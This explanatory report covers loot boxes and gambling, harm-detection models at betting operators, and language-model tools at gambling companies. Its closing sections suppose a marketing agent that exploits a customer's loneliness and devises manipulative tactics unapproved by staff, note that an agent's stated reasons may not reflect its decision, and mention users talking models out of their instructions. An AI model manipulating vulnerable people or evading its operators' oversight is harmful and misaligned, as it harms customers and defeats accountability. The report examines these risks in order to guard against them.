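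Two details weaken the case that loot boxes lead people to gamble. Of the 83 people who did not currently gamble, 35 had gambled before, so some of those who "started" were probably resuming. The people who dropped out of the study had spent more on loot boxes than those who stayed, a median of $100 compared with $50, and nobody knows whether they began to gamble.

Palmer and colleagues also describe a study of Spanish adolescents by González-Cabrera and colleagues. Teenagers who engaged more with loot boxes at the start gambled more online and had more symptoms of problem gambling six months later. Unlike the Canadian study, this one measured gambling problems at follow-up.

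Studies like these can show that people bought loot boxes before they gambled, which is hard to explain if gambling is the only cause of the link. But they can't rule out that a shared trait, such as impulsivity, leads people to do both. An impulsive 15-year-old can buy loot boxes in many games but can't legally open a betting account for several years, so loot boxes would usually come first even if they had no effect on later gambling.

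*Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1* surveyed 1,495 loot box buyers and 1,223 people who bought only non-random items, and was published in 2023. People who used loot boxes in risky ways, such as feeling compelled to open another, tended to be more impulsive and to hold more of the mistaken beliefs common among gamblers. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data, which reduces the risk that they picked out a few lucky results, and 15 of the 23 predictions held up. The findings make it a serious possibility that impulsivity causes both risky loot box use and gambling, but they don't prove it or rule out an additional effect of the loot boxes.

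An experiment could separate the explanations better, because researchers would randomly choose which players encountered the random rewards. *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems*, a 2022 study, found that such rewards in a game did not make people take more risks immediately afterwards. This counts against an immediate effect, but the gateway hypothesis is mainly about habits that develop over months or years.

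A publisher could run a much better test by selling the same items to a random group of adult players at fixed prices instead of in loot boxes, and following everyone for six months. If 13% of the other players started gambling, as in the Canadian study, and 10% of the fixed-price group did, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group, a small number for a popular game.

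On present evidence, people with gambling problems are probably drawn to loot boxes. It is plausible that loot boxes also lead some people to gamble, but nobody has measured that effect separately from the influence of personality. Even if they do not lead anyone to gamble, loot boxes could still harm people who have trouble controlling their gambling, who would be losing money on another product that works in a similar way.

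### Who spends the most

Publishers call their biggest spenders "whales", a term borrowed from casinos, and have often assumed that these players can afford what they spend. Hall and colleagues summarise two studies that compared loot box spending with income and gambling risk. In virtually every income category, the people at greatest risk of gambling harm typically spent the most, so income alone does not explain high spending.

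The newest detailed figures for young people come from Meschik and colleagues, who surveyed 2,308 Austrian school students aged 10 to 19. Of these, 818 had spent money in games in the past year. The figures cover all in-game purchases, not just loot boxes.

The top 10% of these spenders accounted for 61.4% of the money. They spent an average of €1,005 each, compared with about €73 for the rest. The median spender in the survey had €50 a month, or €600 a year, to spend on everything, so €1,005 is a lot of money for someone that age. Yet the heavy spenders' families were no richer, averaging 9.6 out of 13 on a scale of family affluence, against 9.7 for everyone else. The scale is based on things like cars and holidays, so it doesn't measure how much money the students themselves had.

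Signs of gaming disorder, in which people lose control of how much they play, appeared in 14.1% of heavy spenders and 4.2% of the comparison group.

The survey also shows how much of the money came from students who probably had a disorder:

| Group | Share of spenders | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Probable gaming disorder | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Probable gambling disorder | 3.9% | 14.7% |

Students with a probable gambling disorder spent nearly four times their proportionate share, but at least 75% of the money came from students in neither group. Spending was less concentrated among these students than among Connecticut's gamblers, where problem gamblers supplied about eight times their proportionate share, though the surveys used different questionnaires and covered different age groups.

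The gambling figure is also uncertain because it is based on 32 students and a questionnaire not validated in German. A few very large spenders could change it substantially, since the researchers accepted reported spending of up to €15,000 a year.

### Children and the industry's reply

Loot boxes reach many people who are too young to gamble legally. In a survey of nearly 2,500 children for the UK government, 45% had spent money on them, according to DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026). Palmer and colleagues cite a lower figure from British Columbia, where 20% of people aged 11 to 16 had bought one in the past year. Some of the gap may come from differences in the period and age group covered, and in what children count as a loot box.

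The link with problem gambling may be stronger among teenagers. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18 and found an eta squared of 0.120, more than twice the figure in the adult surveys. This could mean that teenagers are more susceptible, or that those interested in gambling turn to loot boxes because, unlike adults, they can't legally bet.

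A larger recent survey, funded by the French gambling regulator, found that 39% of 5,000 people aged 15 to 17 played gambling-style games. It could not prove that such games lead to gambling either (Tupikova, 2026, *ANJ Study Finds 39% of French Teenagers Play Gambling Style Games*).

The industry's main answer is that parents can control what their children buy. Nick Poole, who leads the British trade body Ukie, says it shares the government's aim that no child should be able to buy a loot box without a parent's knowledge or consent. He points to parental controls, spending limits, age ratings and free guides for parents. These tools help parents who know about them and understand what they are for, but a third of the parents in the government's survey lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes.

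Hall and colleagues tested how well 595 adults could recognise loot boxes. Participants saw ten screenshots, five of which contained a loot box, and rated how certain they were that each one did. Given one screenshot with a loot box and one without, parents would rate the one with the loot box higher about 72% of the time, compared with 77% for adults without children and 50% for guessing. Both groups were even worse at recognising receipts for loot boxes, which are often the first sign a parent gets that a child has bought one.

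The way children pay also makes supervision harder. Among the Austrian students who had spent money in games, 64% had used prepaid cards and 18% had used a parent's bank or credit card. Limits on a parent's card would not cover much of this spending, although a limit on the child's game account could.

Meschik and colleagues note that the industry has also compared loot boxes to Kinder Surprise, the chocolate eggs with an unknown toy inside. The comparison is fair in one respect, since many children buy random toys and football stickers without coming to harm. Some evidence also suggests that chance alone is not the problem. *Needs, Passions and Loot Boxes* cites research by Drummond and colleagues in which less readily available purchases, such as those in card games, did not show the same link with problem gambling.

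But if availability makes the difference, the comparison with chocolate eggs doesn't help the industry much. A child who wants another egg has to go to a shop and buy it. In a game, the child can get the next box with one tap at any hour, and the publisher can choose when to offer it at half price.

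## Using the same data to detect and stop harm

A company that can predict when a customer will buy another loot box or place another bet can search the same records for signs of harm. Several regulators already require gambling operators to do this. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 11 commercial detection systems, six built by operators for their own use and five sold by outside vendors. Detecting a problem helps the customer only if the operator then acts, which usually reduces its revenue.

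### How a detection model works

A harm-detection model uses the same records of deposits, bets and withdrawals as an uplift model. Analysts turn these into behavioural markers, such as the number of deposits in a day or a withdrawal that the customer cancels before the money arrives. They also need a label for each past customer showing whether that person came to harm. The model learns which combinations of markers were common among customers who came to harm, then converts a new customer's markers into a risk score. Analysts test the model on customers who were not in its training data, because it can memorise quirks of that data. The operator then sets a threshold score and chooses a response for everyone above it, such as a message, a phone call or a deposit limit.

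An uplift model and a harm model could use the same markers, but the uplift model learns from which players lost more after a bonus, and the harm model learns from which players got into trouble. The choice of label therefore largely determines what a harm model finds.

Self-exclusion is a convenient label for gambling problems because operators already record it. But some people self-exclude to prevent a problem or just to close an account, and many people with a serious problem never self-exclude. Suppose an operator has 2,000 customers with a gambling problem, of whom 200 self-exclude, and 300 customers without a problem also self-exclude. A model that predicted self-exclusion with 100% accuracy would flag all 500, including the 300 without a problem, and miss 1,800 of the 2,000 who have one.

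Answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) measure the problem more directly, but customers may not be candid with an operator. The questions also cover all of a person's gambling. Someone who bets £5 a week with one operator and loses their wages at another would count as a problem gambler in the first operator's data, even though their betting record there would not show why.

A third option is to ask experts to read customers' records and judge who is at risk. The vendor Mindway AI advertises that its model agrees with experts 87% of the time. Outsiders can't check this number, and it would mean little without the share of customers the experts considered at risk. If that share were 10%, a model that flagged nobody would agree with the experts 90% of the time. Even perfect agreement would only show that the model matches the experts' judgments, which could be wrong.

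### Why most flags are false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a model separates people. Sensitivity is the share of problem gamblers it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. Take an operator with 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 are problem gamblers, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

problem gamblers flagged = 80% × 2,000 = 1,600

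other customers flagged = 10% × 98,000 = 9,800

Only 14% of the 11,400 people the model flags are problem gamblers. The model wrongly flags a small share of the other customers, but those customers outnumber problem gamblers 49 to 1.

The operator can get fewer false alarms by raising the threshold, at the price of missing more people. The second row below shows what might happen:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Problem gamblers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
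|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80% | 90% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| Higher | 40% | 99% | 800 | 980 | 45% |

An operator could present the higher threshold as an improvement because the share of flags that are correct has tripled, even though the model now detects half as many of the people in trouble.

How often a flag is correct also depends on how common problem gambling is among the customers. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16% of online casino or slots gamblers worldwide meet the criteria for problem gambling. If 16% of this operator's customers did, the model with the lower threshold would flag 21,200 people, of whom about 60% would be problem gamblers. A vendor that tested its product on heavy casino players could therefore accurately report a higher success rate than a lottery company would get from the same product.

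Whether 14% is good enough depends on the response. Freezing 11,400 accounts to reach 1,600 people would be hard to defend, but if those accounts only stopped receiving free bets, the other 9,800 people would lose very little.

### Which markers have evidence behind them

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission, the state's regulator, paid for the most detailed review of these markers. Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff (2025), in *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response*, collected 68 studies that used objective records of gambling, and sorted the markers into 65 types. They gave each type a score from 0 to 10, which combines the number of studies that used it with the quality of those studies. An average marker scores 5. The table shows some of the results:

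| Marker | Times it appeared in the studies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deposit | 7 | 6.5 |
| Amount deposited | 22 | 6.5 |
| Number of deposits | 20 | 6.4 |
| Amount received in bonuses | 7 | 6.2 |
| Amount bet | 52 | 5.6 |
| Time of day | 16 | 4.7 |
| Contact from the customer | 1 | 2.8 |

Payment markers took the top four places and five of the top ten. Researchers used betting markers more often, but payment markers tended to appear in better studies. Deposits may also be more revealing than stakes because players stake their winnings again, so deposits are closer to the money that leaves someone's bank account.

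As a group, payment markers scored only slightly higher than betting markers, averaging 5.5 against 5.3. The score measures how much good research supports a marker, not how well the marker predicts harm on its own. Most of the models used many markers, so a mediocre marker could score highly by appearing in good models.

A low score may also just reflect a lack of research. Britain's Gambling Commission recommends that operators monitor contact from customers, but only one study in the review included it. Kavita Fischer's emails to her VIP host about quitting suggest that such messages can be very informative.

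The high score for bonuses is awkward for operators because it means their own marketing decisions help to identify customers at risk. This is true whether bonuses lead people to gamble more or operators send more bonuses to people who already gamble heavily.

### Comparing the models

Of the 68 studies, 43 tried to predict which players were at risk. The Massachusetts review rated the performance of 20 as strong, which could mean, for example, that a model had more than a 75% chance of scoring a random at-risk player higher than a random player not at risk. It rated 14 as weak, some of them barely better than chance. About half of the 43 relied on proxies such as self-exclusion or account closure, and only about a quarter used a validated questionnaire. Just seven used players from outside Europe, so the results may not apply to American sportsbooks. Ghaharian and colleagues had to leave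 out many commercial tools because the vendors disclose too little about how the tools work.

The most convincing models use questionnaire answers as labels and are tested on customers who were not in the training data. The benchmarks paper by Ghaharian and colleagues cites several studies that used the PGSI or similar questionnaires. One found that models could detect at-risk gamblers in countries missing from the training data, though adding local data helped. Another got better results from separate models for each type of gambling. Other research found that models transfer poorly between brands and become less reliable over time.

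These studies don't establish which model is best, because they used different players, labels and measures of success. If the data include both daily players and people who bet once a year, a model can score well by learning only to tell those two groups apart, when the useful task is to find the daily players who are in trouble.

Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues therefore propose shared benchmarks, meaning standard datasets with a fixed task and agreed measures. In one of their examples, a model uses data from a customer's first seven days of play to predict whether that person will score 5 or more on the PGSI six months later. Developers could submit their software to an independent body, which would test it on data the developers had never seen. A regulator could then compare two vendors' products fairly without either vendor having to publish its methods.

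The main obstacle to building the benchmarks is getting the data. Researchers have long relied on one old, public set of records from a single betting site, bwin. Companies have little reason to volunteer newer records that might make their product look bad, so the law may well have to require them to share the data. Massachusetts already requires casinos to supply anonymised customer data for research.

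### The model DraftKings shelved

DraftKings staff built a model to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem, according to the New York Times investigation quoted by Defector. Jake Shannin, who worked on it, said the team found it was possible "even with simple rules to get a better-than-guessing sense" of who would need help. In early 2025 the team was ready to present the model to executives including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the company cancelled the meeting on the day it was due to take place. Two former employees said that DraftKings had shelved two other attempts to build similar models.

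Kalani told the Times that the company's leaders had decided together not to try to predict problem gambling this way. She said they thought the approach "wasn't evidence-based" and the existing system was a "better methodology".

She has a point about this model. A model that flagged 12% of problem gamblers and 10% of everyone else would be better than guessing, but nearly 98% of its flags would be wrong. The benchmarks paper shows that there is also no agreed way to establish that such a model works.

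But her answer rules out all predictive models, even though the Massachusetts review rated performance as strong in 20 of the 43 predictive studies. DraftKings could have scored its customers for six months without acting on the scores, then checked who self-excluded or asked for help. It was willing to test its elasticity model on real customers, so it seems to have demanded more evidence for the model that would have reduced its revenue.

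The existing system also has to decide who might be at risk. Fortune (2024) reports that DraftKings staff contact people who seem to be betting for too long or spending a worrying amount. DraftKings (2025) listed real-time alerts about abnormal play among its safeguards in a presentation to Alaska legislators. Such alerts are simple predictions, and without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether they work better than the model the company shelved.

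Operators may have another reason to avoid detection tools. Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff interviewed experts who said some companies might not want to analyse customers' bank data because doing so could bring more scrutiny or legal liability. The RTM case suggests that a risk score could create the same problem. There is no evidence that this concern influenced DraftKings.

### A reporter who bet like a problem gambler

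ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, tested DraftKings' safeguards. Its reporter Jake Pearson spent about ten weeks in spring 2026 imitating someone losing control of their gambling, with advice from professional bettors, recovering addicts and addiction specialists. He had been betting about $40 at a time for fun, and worked up to $1,500 on a single game. He placed 64 bets on tennis in one two-hour spree and played 500 rounds of blackjack in a weekend. By the end of the test he had lost $10,000.

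About a week in, Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by chasing his losses with bigger bets. The next day, Pearson and Alcantara write, DraftKings invited him to its "VIP Showcase", a trial for the VIP scheme. In *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account*, Pearson (2026) says he received full VIP status and a personal host after three weeks and about $6,000 of losses. His first safer-gambling prompt also came after about a week, and he clicked "I Understand" and carried on betting. The prompt appeared because the law required it, not because of his pattern of betting.

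One account can show that a miss is possible, but not how often misses happen. A system that detects 80% of problem gamblers will miss one in five, so a single miss is weak evidence against it. Three accounts like Pearson's all going unnoticed would be much stronger evidence, because such a system would miss all three less than 1% of the time. The test also doesn't show whether the software failed to notice Pearson or flagged him and nobody acted.

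The result is more serious than an ordinary miss. Specialists had helped Pearson make the signs obvious, so his account should have been easier to spot than most. DraftKings also singled him out for extra attention, because some part of the company noticed his heavy losses and treated them as a reason to keep him.

Professional gamblers seem to expect this. *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts* describes skilled bettors who imitate problem gamblers so that sportsbooks won't restrict them. One uses a bot to log in to his accounts between 2 and 4 a.m. every day, and another requests withdrawals and then reverses them. The trick makes sense only if bookmakers welcome customers who look out of control, so it is indirect evidence that Pearson's experience was not an isolated case. It also makes detection harder, because a model that relies on late-night logins will flag some professionals,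 and an operator that knows about the trick has an excuse to ignore the real cases.

*Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Louisiana's gambling regulator postponed renewing DraftKings' five-year licence, partly in response to Pearson's earlier article and the Times investigation. The regulator gave the company a four-month permit while investigators look into the issues. In late October, DraftKings closed Pearson's account without explanation, when he had not bet for months.

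### What helps after a flag

The simplest response is to tell customers about tools they can use themselves. DraftKings (2025) told the Massachusetts regulator that in the third quarter of 2025 an average of 5.56% of its players in the state had set any kind of limit. Most of them used deposit limits, and only 0.15% of players had a limit on losses. Far more players used information about their gambling. DraftKings (2025) said in its first-quarter report that nearly half of all its players had used a page showing their deposits, bets and results in the year since the page's launch. It also offers Gamalyze, a Mindway AI tool that gives players feedback to help them reflect on their play.

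These figures show how many people use the tools, not whether they gamble less as a result. When MNAPG, a Minnesota problem-gambling organisation, asked how DraftKings measures success, a company representative listed adoption rates, customer feedback and independent research. Adoption could rise every year without harm falling, especially if the people who set limits were already careful.

Operators can also interrupt a customer who hasn't asked for help. Defector describes a New Jersey rule that required operators to freeze an account and show a prompt once a customer had deposited $2,500. One DraftKings customer reached that amount in early 2020, about a month after joining, and then kept depositing more and more. The rule didn't require a second freeze. His case can't show how many other people stopped at the prompt, but it illustrates the weakness of a single early warning that isn't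 repeated if the customer's situation gets worse.

The best evidence is for switching off marketing, since people who opted out of it in the Australian trial spent much less than the controls. All the participants were willing to opt out, so the effect might be smaller for people flagged by a model. Even so, switching off marketing costs little, hardly inconveniences anyone flagged by mistake, and doesn't require the customer to do anything.

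Phone calls cost more and are harder to evaluate. If an operator called all 11,400 people flagged at the lower threshold and prevented serious losses for a third of the problem gamblers among them, that would be an excellent result, but it would change the outcome for fewer than 5% of the people called. A small trial could easily miss an effect of that size. Researchers would also need to track spending with other companies, since someone who resents the call can open an account elsewhere.

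### Revenue and risk in one company

A company's revenue score and risk score for the same customer will often conflict. Fischer says in her complaint, according to Front Office Sports, that she asked DraftKings for a loan to pay her mortgage and added that she probably needed to quit gambling soon. She says her VIP host then asked whether she was "still playing within your means/budget". The host was therefore checking whether she should stop while also being responsible for keeping her as a customer. DraftKings still relies on hosts for some of this work. Mitic (2026) reports in *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply* that the company listed checks by hosts among its safeguards in its November reply to Congress.

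One way to combine the scores is to subtract a penalty for risk:

adjusted value = value of the offer − penalty × probability that the customer has a gambling problem

Player B's £10 bonus was worth £70 to the operator. If the risk model gives B a 14% chance of having a problem, a penalty of £200 reduces the adjusted value to £42, and B still gets the bonus. A penalty of £1,000 reduces it to −£70, and B doesn't. The company sets the penalty, which works as a price for sending an offer to a problem gambler.

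This method protects the most profitable customers least. In the earlier VIP example, the operator spent £200 on a gift to keep £3,000 of the customer's expected losses, a gain of £2,800. Even if the risk model put the probability that this customer had a gambling problem at 100%, a £1,000 penalty would still leave a gain of £1,800, so the system would send the gift.

A hard block avoids this problem because nobody above the risk threshold gets an offer, however profitable they are. Regulators can also check it easily by looking for promotions sent to flagged customers. Ohio has proposed a similar rule that would limit when sportsbooks can advertise to people who have opted into safer-gambling tools. Pearson kept receiving promotions after he had opted into such tools.

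The weak point of a hard block is the threshold. If offers would have earned the operator £20 a month from each flagged customer, blocking them for all 11,400 costs it £228,000 a month, and about 86% of that lost income would have come from people without a gambling problem. That gives the marketing team a reasonable-sounding argument for raising the threshold. Sky Betting & Gaming had a block of this kind, but its triggers were set so high that it never stopped the emails to RTM.

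That is a good reason to give control of the threshold to people whose pay doesn't depend on revenue. They could work in a separate department with the power to overrule marketing, though the same chief executive would usually be in charge of both. An outside body would be more independent. Spain's gambling regulator has a legal mandate to establish a single detection model that every licensed operator must use. This would stop operators from picking a weak model because it was cheap or rarely flagged anyone, but a flaw in the common model would affect every operator's customers. The rules would also need to specify what operators must do after flagging someone, or an operator could correctly identify a problem gambler and leave the next step to a VIP host.

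## What language-model agents do in gambling companies

Gambling companies use models to score customers for bonuses or signs of harm, and staff or other software act on the scores. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can also write to customers and talk with them. A language-model agent uses this kind of model to plan and to operate software tools with little human direction, for example to look up an account or credit a bonus.

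By late 2026, gambling companies had chatbots that talked to customers and software that carried out office tasks on request. No operator is publicly known to have combined them in an agent that decides for itself how to deal with each customer.

### Betting assistants

Sportsbet has an AI Assistant that answers members' questions about certain races, according to the Australian Communications and Media Authority. Ladbrokes, which belongs to the British group Entain, offers a similar tool called Form Genius. Sportsbet's assistant is meant to help people choose bets, but Sportsbet tells members in a disclaimer not to rely on any information it produces.

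FanDuel, which has the same owner as Sportsbet, has gone a little further with its assistant, AceAI. FanDuel's *T1 2026 Sports Wagering Report* (2026), a presentation to the Massachusetts regulator, says that AceAI finds statistics and turns plain-language requests into betslips. FanDuel says it designed the tool not to recommend bets. AceAI had answered 158,000 queries shortly before the football World Cup in June 2026, according to Hello Rookie's *FanDuel’s AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries*. That isn't many for a company that counted about 202,000 users in Massachusetts alone in March.

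An assistant can affect what people lose without recommending anything. The article *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes how AceAI helps customers build bets that pay out only if several things happen, such as a team winning and its star player scoring. If the bookmaker has a 5% edge on each part and multiplies the odds together, its edge on a three-part bet is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Customers lose an average of £1.43 on a £10 bet of this kind, compared with 50p on a £10 single bet. A tool that makes complicated bets easier to place could therefore raise revenue even if customers chose every part themselves.

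In July 2026 the bookmaker BetCris launched a sportsbook on WhatsApp, according to iGB's *Can conversational betting become iGaming's next growth channel?* (2026). This could make it harder to stop gambling, because someone can delete a betting app but may need WhatsApp to talk to their family.

Other assistants come from companies that don't take bets. One called Monster costs $77 a month, which is more than someone betting $10 a week would stake in that time. It tracks the results of a customer's bets and tailors its analysis to their strategy.

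### Chatbots and AI dealers

Sportsbet also has a customer-service chatbot that fully resolves over a third of chat enquiries, with a stated accuracy of 94%. The Australian regulator doesn't explain how Sportsbet measured accuracy or which enquiries the chatbot gets wrong. The type of enquiry matters because a wrong answer to someone trying to close their account could cost them much more than a wrong answer about the rules of a bonus.

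Vendors now connect such chatbots to customers' records. Comm100, which sells support software, says its agent can look up a player's recent transactions, identify whether they prefer sport or casino games, and predict their question before they finish typing it. The company presents this as better service, which it probably is for someone with a missing withdrawal, but the same connection would also let a chatbot bring up a customer's favourite game when they only wanted to change their password.

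The clearest example of a chatbot with a hidden commercial purpose is one that Sportsbet launched in 2025, which imitated an Australian football commentator. The regulator cites a report by the news site Crikey that the chatbot had instructions to promote Sportsbet "subtly". Fans who thought they were chatting about football would have had little reason to treat its replies as advertising. It is unknown how many people used it or whether they bet more as a result.

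Some online casinos outside Australia, where online casinos are illegal, use AI-generated dealers that respond to players in real time. *How AI is creating a new category of casino game* (Squires, 2026) reports that the supplier ICONIC21 sees conversational games as a new category between ordinary online casino games and tables with human dealers on video, and thinks they are unlikely to replace human dealers. Agora, which sells software for live conversation, says an AI tipster that talks to bettors during a match "reduces drop-off and increases bet frequency". This is a sales pitch, and it doesn't show that any operator has bought the tipster or that it works.

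### Agents for marketing staff

The systems closest to full agents are used by staff rather than players. According to iGB's *SOFTSWISS advances AI integration in Casino Operations*, the casino software supplier SOFTSWISS launched a tool in October 2026 that carries out office tasks staff choose and request in ordinary language. SOFTSWISS says the tool will speed up the preparation of promotions.

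Optimove advertises its marketing agents to gambling operators as AI that "reasons, plans, and acts". Xtremepush's *AI agents for iGaming* describes a system that warns operators when a VIP seems likely to leave and delivers bonuses instantly, with "human approval gates". Xtremepush says Funstage, one of the operators that use its platform, increased customers' lifetime value by 199.4%. If lifetime value means the amount customers lose over the time they stay, that amount roughly tripled. Xtremepush doesn't explain what the figure is compared with or show that agents caused the increase.

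The control that human approval provides depends on what staff approve. If an agent wrote a different message to each of 100,000 customers, an employee who spent ten seconds checking each one would need about 278 hours. The operator would be more likely to approve a general plan or check a sample, so most customers would receive messages that nobody at the company had read.

Operators also use language models to look for signs of harm. The Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* reports that the bookmaker Fanatics uses them to scan customers' messages for signs of distress and alert its safer-gambling specialists. A separate model scores customers' risk from their behaviour. The company says this model doesn't act on its own and that staff decide whether to contact or suspend a customer.

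The table gives the latest known status of these and two other tools. The Australian regulator reports that FairPlay Sports Media was testing a betting assistant in 2025. iGB's *Coolbet chooses Golden Whale to transform player engagement* describes a plan to automate bonuses with what sounds more like a scoring model than an agent.

| Tool | Status | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Sportsbet AI Assistant, Ladbrokes Form Genius | Live | Answers questions about races |
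| FanDuel AceAI | Live | Finds statistics and prepares betslips |
| BetCris on WhatsApp | Live | Offers betting through a chat |
| Sportsbet support chatbot | Live | Resolves some enquiries without staff |
| Fanatics message scanning | Live | Alerts specialists to possible distress |
| SOFTSWISS office assistant | Launched October 2026 | Carries out tasks that staff request |
| Xtremepush and Optimove marketing agents | On sale; use by operators unclear | Plan or deliver promotions, according to the vendors |
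| FairPlay's Teammate | In testing, August 2025 | Suggests bets |
| Coolbet's bonus system | Announced October 2026 | Will predict behaviour and optimise bonuses |

*The State of AI in Gaming 2026* (2026), a survey of 83 gambling companies by the UNLV International Gaming Institute, suggests that agents are still much less common than chatbots. Of the companies that answered, 81.5% used generative AI and 66.7% used chatbots or virtual assistants, but only 32.1% used "AI agents & reasoning systems". The last figure is a poor guide to how many companies let agents deal with customers, because the category could include a programmer's coding assistant and only 11 of the 83 companies were online operators.

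The companies were also more worried about security flaws in AI systems, which 58% gave one of the two highest ratings on a five-point scale of concern, than about the risk that AI would make problem gambling worse, which 23% rated that highly.

An operator or publisher could be using a more autonomous agent without outsiders knowing. The survey ended in March 2026 and the Australian regulator's research ended in December 2025, and neither covers the publishers of video games with loot boxes. Companies also have good reason to keep successful marketing methods secret.

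### How an agent could manage a customer

Suppose an operator tells an agent to increase revenue from customers who have stopped betting. One of them, Anna, used to bet on Friday nights but has not bet for two weeks. An agent with access to her account and past chats could do the following:

1. Read her record, including a remark to a support chatbot that she plays when the house feels quiet.
2. Form a hypothesis that she gambles partly for company.
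3. Write her a friendly message for ten o'clock on Friday night.
4. Choose a £5 free bet to go with it.
5. Chat with her about tennis when she replies.
6. Check the result and find that she deposited £40 after a long conversation, without using the free bet.
7. Revise its plan by offering conversation next Friday and saving the £5.

The agent exploited Anna's loneliness without anyone telling it to, because its objective rewarded bringing her back cheaply and it found that conversation cost less than a bonus.

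Ghaharian and colleagues held two discussion groups with a total of eight experts for their Massachusetts report. The experts said that AI already automates many of a casino host's tasks, such as estimating what a player will spend on the next visit and tailoring offers. They described a future use in which agents would check whether a player qualifies for an offer, then design and send it.

The next table compares such an agent with the two things it could replace:

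| Step | Scoring model | VIP host | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Uses features chosen by analysts, for every customer | Knows a limited group well, including their messages | Could read records and messages for every customer |
| Form a hypothesis | Predicts a response without explaining it | Guesses from experience | Could write down a guess, which may be wrong |
| Write a message | Relies on staff or templates | Writes to one customer at a time | Could write a different message to everyone |
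| Choose an offer | Ranks a fixed list | Uses judgement within a budget | Could choose from a list or design a new offer |
| Hold a conversation | Cannot | Can, when available | Could at any hour |
| Judge the result | Compares predictions with later bets | Notices what the customer does and says | Could check bets and replies within minutes |
| Revise the plan | Changes when retrained or updated | Adapts during the conversation | Could adapt during the conversation |

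An agent would combine the reach of a scoring model with much of a host's flexibility. Operators may well try agents first on ordinary customers, who already get automated messages. The industry seems unsure about using agents for its best customers. iGB's *Debate*, an advertisement for a September 2026 webinar, lists questions about whether panellists would let an AI agent talk to the rapper Drake if he were their client, and whether a human or an agent would be more likely to protect a VIP from a bad decision.

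### When personal attention becomes cheap

No operator is known to run the whole sequence, so its effects on customers can only be inferred. The most predictable effect is on operators' costs. Suppose a VIP host costs £50,000 a year and looks after 200 customers, or £250 per customer. If the host's attention increases a customer's losses by 10%, it is profitable only with customers who would otherwise lose more than £2,500 a year.

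Suppose an agent can review a customer's account and write to them every week for 10p a time, or £5.20 a year. If it is as persuasive as a host, it pays for itself with any customer who loses more than £52 a year. The median British gambler in the bank records from 2022 lost £95, so the operator could profitably assign an agent to more than half of its customers. If the agent were only a quarter as persuasive, the threshold would be £208, still far below the host's £2,500.

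An agent could easily target customers a VIP host would ignore, such as someone on a low wage who loses £600 a year. Like RTM, that person might be too poor to reach the financial triggers that block marketing.

Agents would also make it cheaper to protect players. An operator might refuse to pay staff to phone all 11,400 people flagged by the imperfect harm-detection model described earlier, but an agent could write to them all for £1,140, at 10p each. It is not known whether a message from an agent would help as much as a call from a trained person.

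### What customers reveal in conversation

A betting record can show that someone deposited five times on Sunday but not that they had just come home from a funeral. People may tell a chatbot about debt, grief or loneliness without being asked, especially if it is friendly and available at 3 a.m. Kavita Fischer gave her VIP host similar clues.

At Fanatics, a message that suggests distress goes to a safer-gambling specialist. A marketing agent could use the same message to work out when the customer is most likely to want a distraction. One expert in the Massachusetts discussions warned that AI could present a bet "as a friend", and participants worried that chatbots could become subtly predatory.

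An operator could reduce this risk by keeping support conversations out of its marketing systems. The operator would still have to flag customers whom the marketing agent must not contact, but the flag could leave out the reason.

### Tactics that nobody approved

A bandit algorithm usually chooses from messages that staff have written, so a manager can read the whole list and remove anything unacceptable. When an agent writes its own messages, there is no such list to check. The agent might learn that asking about a customer's children gets more replies, or that implying disappointment brings people back, and use either tactic before anyone at the company has thought to forbid it.

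Responsibility could also be harder to establish when an agent develops a tactic that its operator never requested. Sportsbet's football chatbot was reportedly instructed to promote the company "subtly", which states the tactic explicitly. If an operator told an agent only to increase revenue and the agent began promoting the company subtly by itself, investigators would find no such instruction and would have to infer the tactic from thousands of conversations.

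The agent's own explanation might not help much. The agent can write that it sent an offer because the customer likes tennis, but that may not be what led to the decision. With a scoring model, an analyst can change one input, such as the number of deposits, and see how the score changes. Ghaharian and colleagues' experts said that operators and regulators already favour simple harm-detection models because they want to know the reasons for a decision. Those reasons would be much harder to establish with an agent.

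### What an agent could do better

An agent could still be easier to supervise than a VIP host, whose reasons are also hard to check and who may persuade customers over the phone or at a party. An operator could save every message an agent sends, every record it opens and every bonus it credits. RTM needed a data request and a lawsuit to find out how Sky Betting & Gaming had treated him. With complete logs, an investigator could search for every customer who mentioned debt and see what the agent did next.

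A regulator could also test an agent in ways it could never test a host. It could create 1,000 copies of an imaginary customer, add a message about missed rent to half of them, and compare the offers each half received. If the customers who mentioned rent got as many free bets as the others, the agent's explanations would hardly matter. Kasra Ghaharian told the Washington Examiner that he would like gambling regulators to require specific safety tests for language models that deal with customers.

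An agent could also follow a rule such as "if a customer mentions debt, stop all offers and alert a specialist" at any hour, with no sales bonus at stake. It might recognise a hint that a search for the word "debt" would miss, such as "I can't tell my wife about this month". But it could misread a joke, and its answers might be poor even when it recognised the problem. Ghaharian and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which two widely used language models often gave inappropriate or inaccurate answers to questions about problem gambling. Those models are now old, so current ones may do better.

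Written instructions are also weaker than limits built into the software. Users can sometimes persuade language models to ignore their instructions, so someone desperate to keep playing might convince an agent that a remark about debt was a joke. A block in the bonus system would still stop offers to flagged customers, whatever the agent requested.

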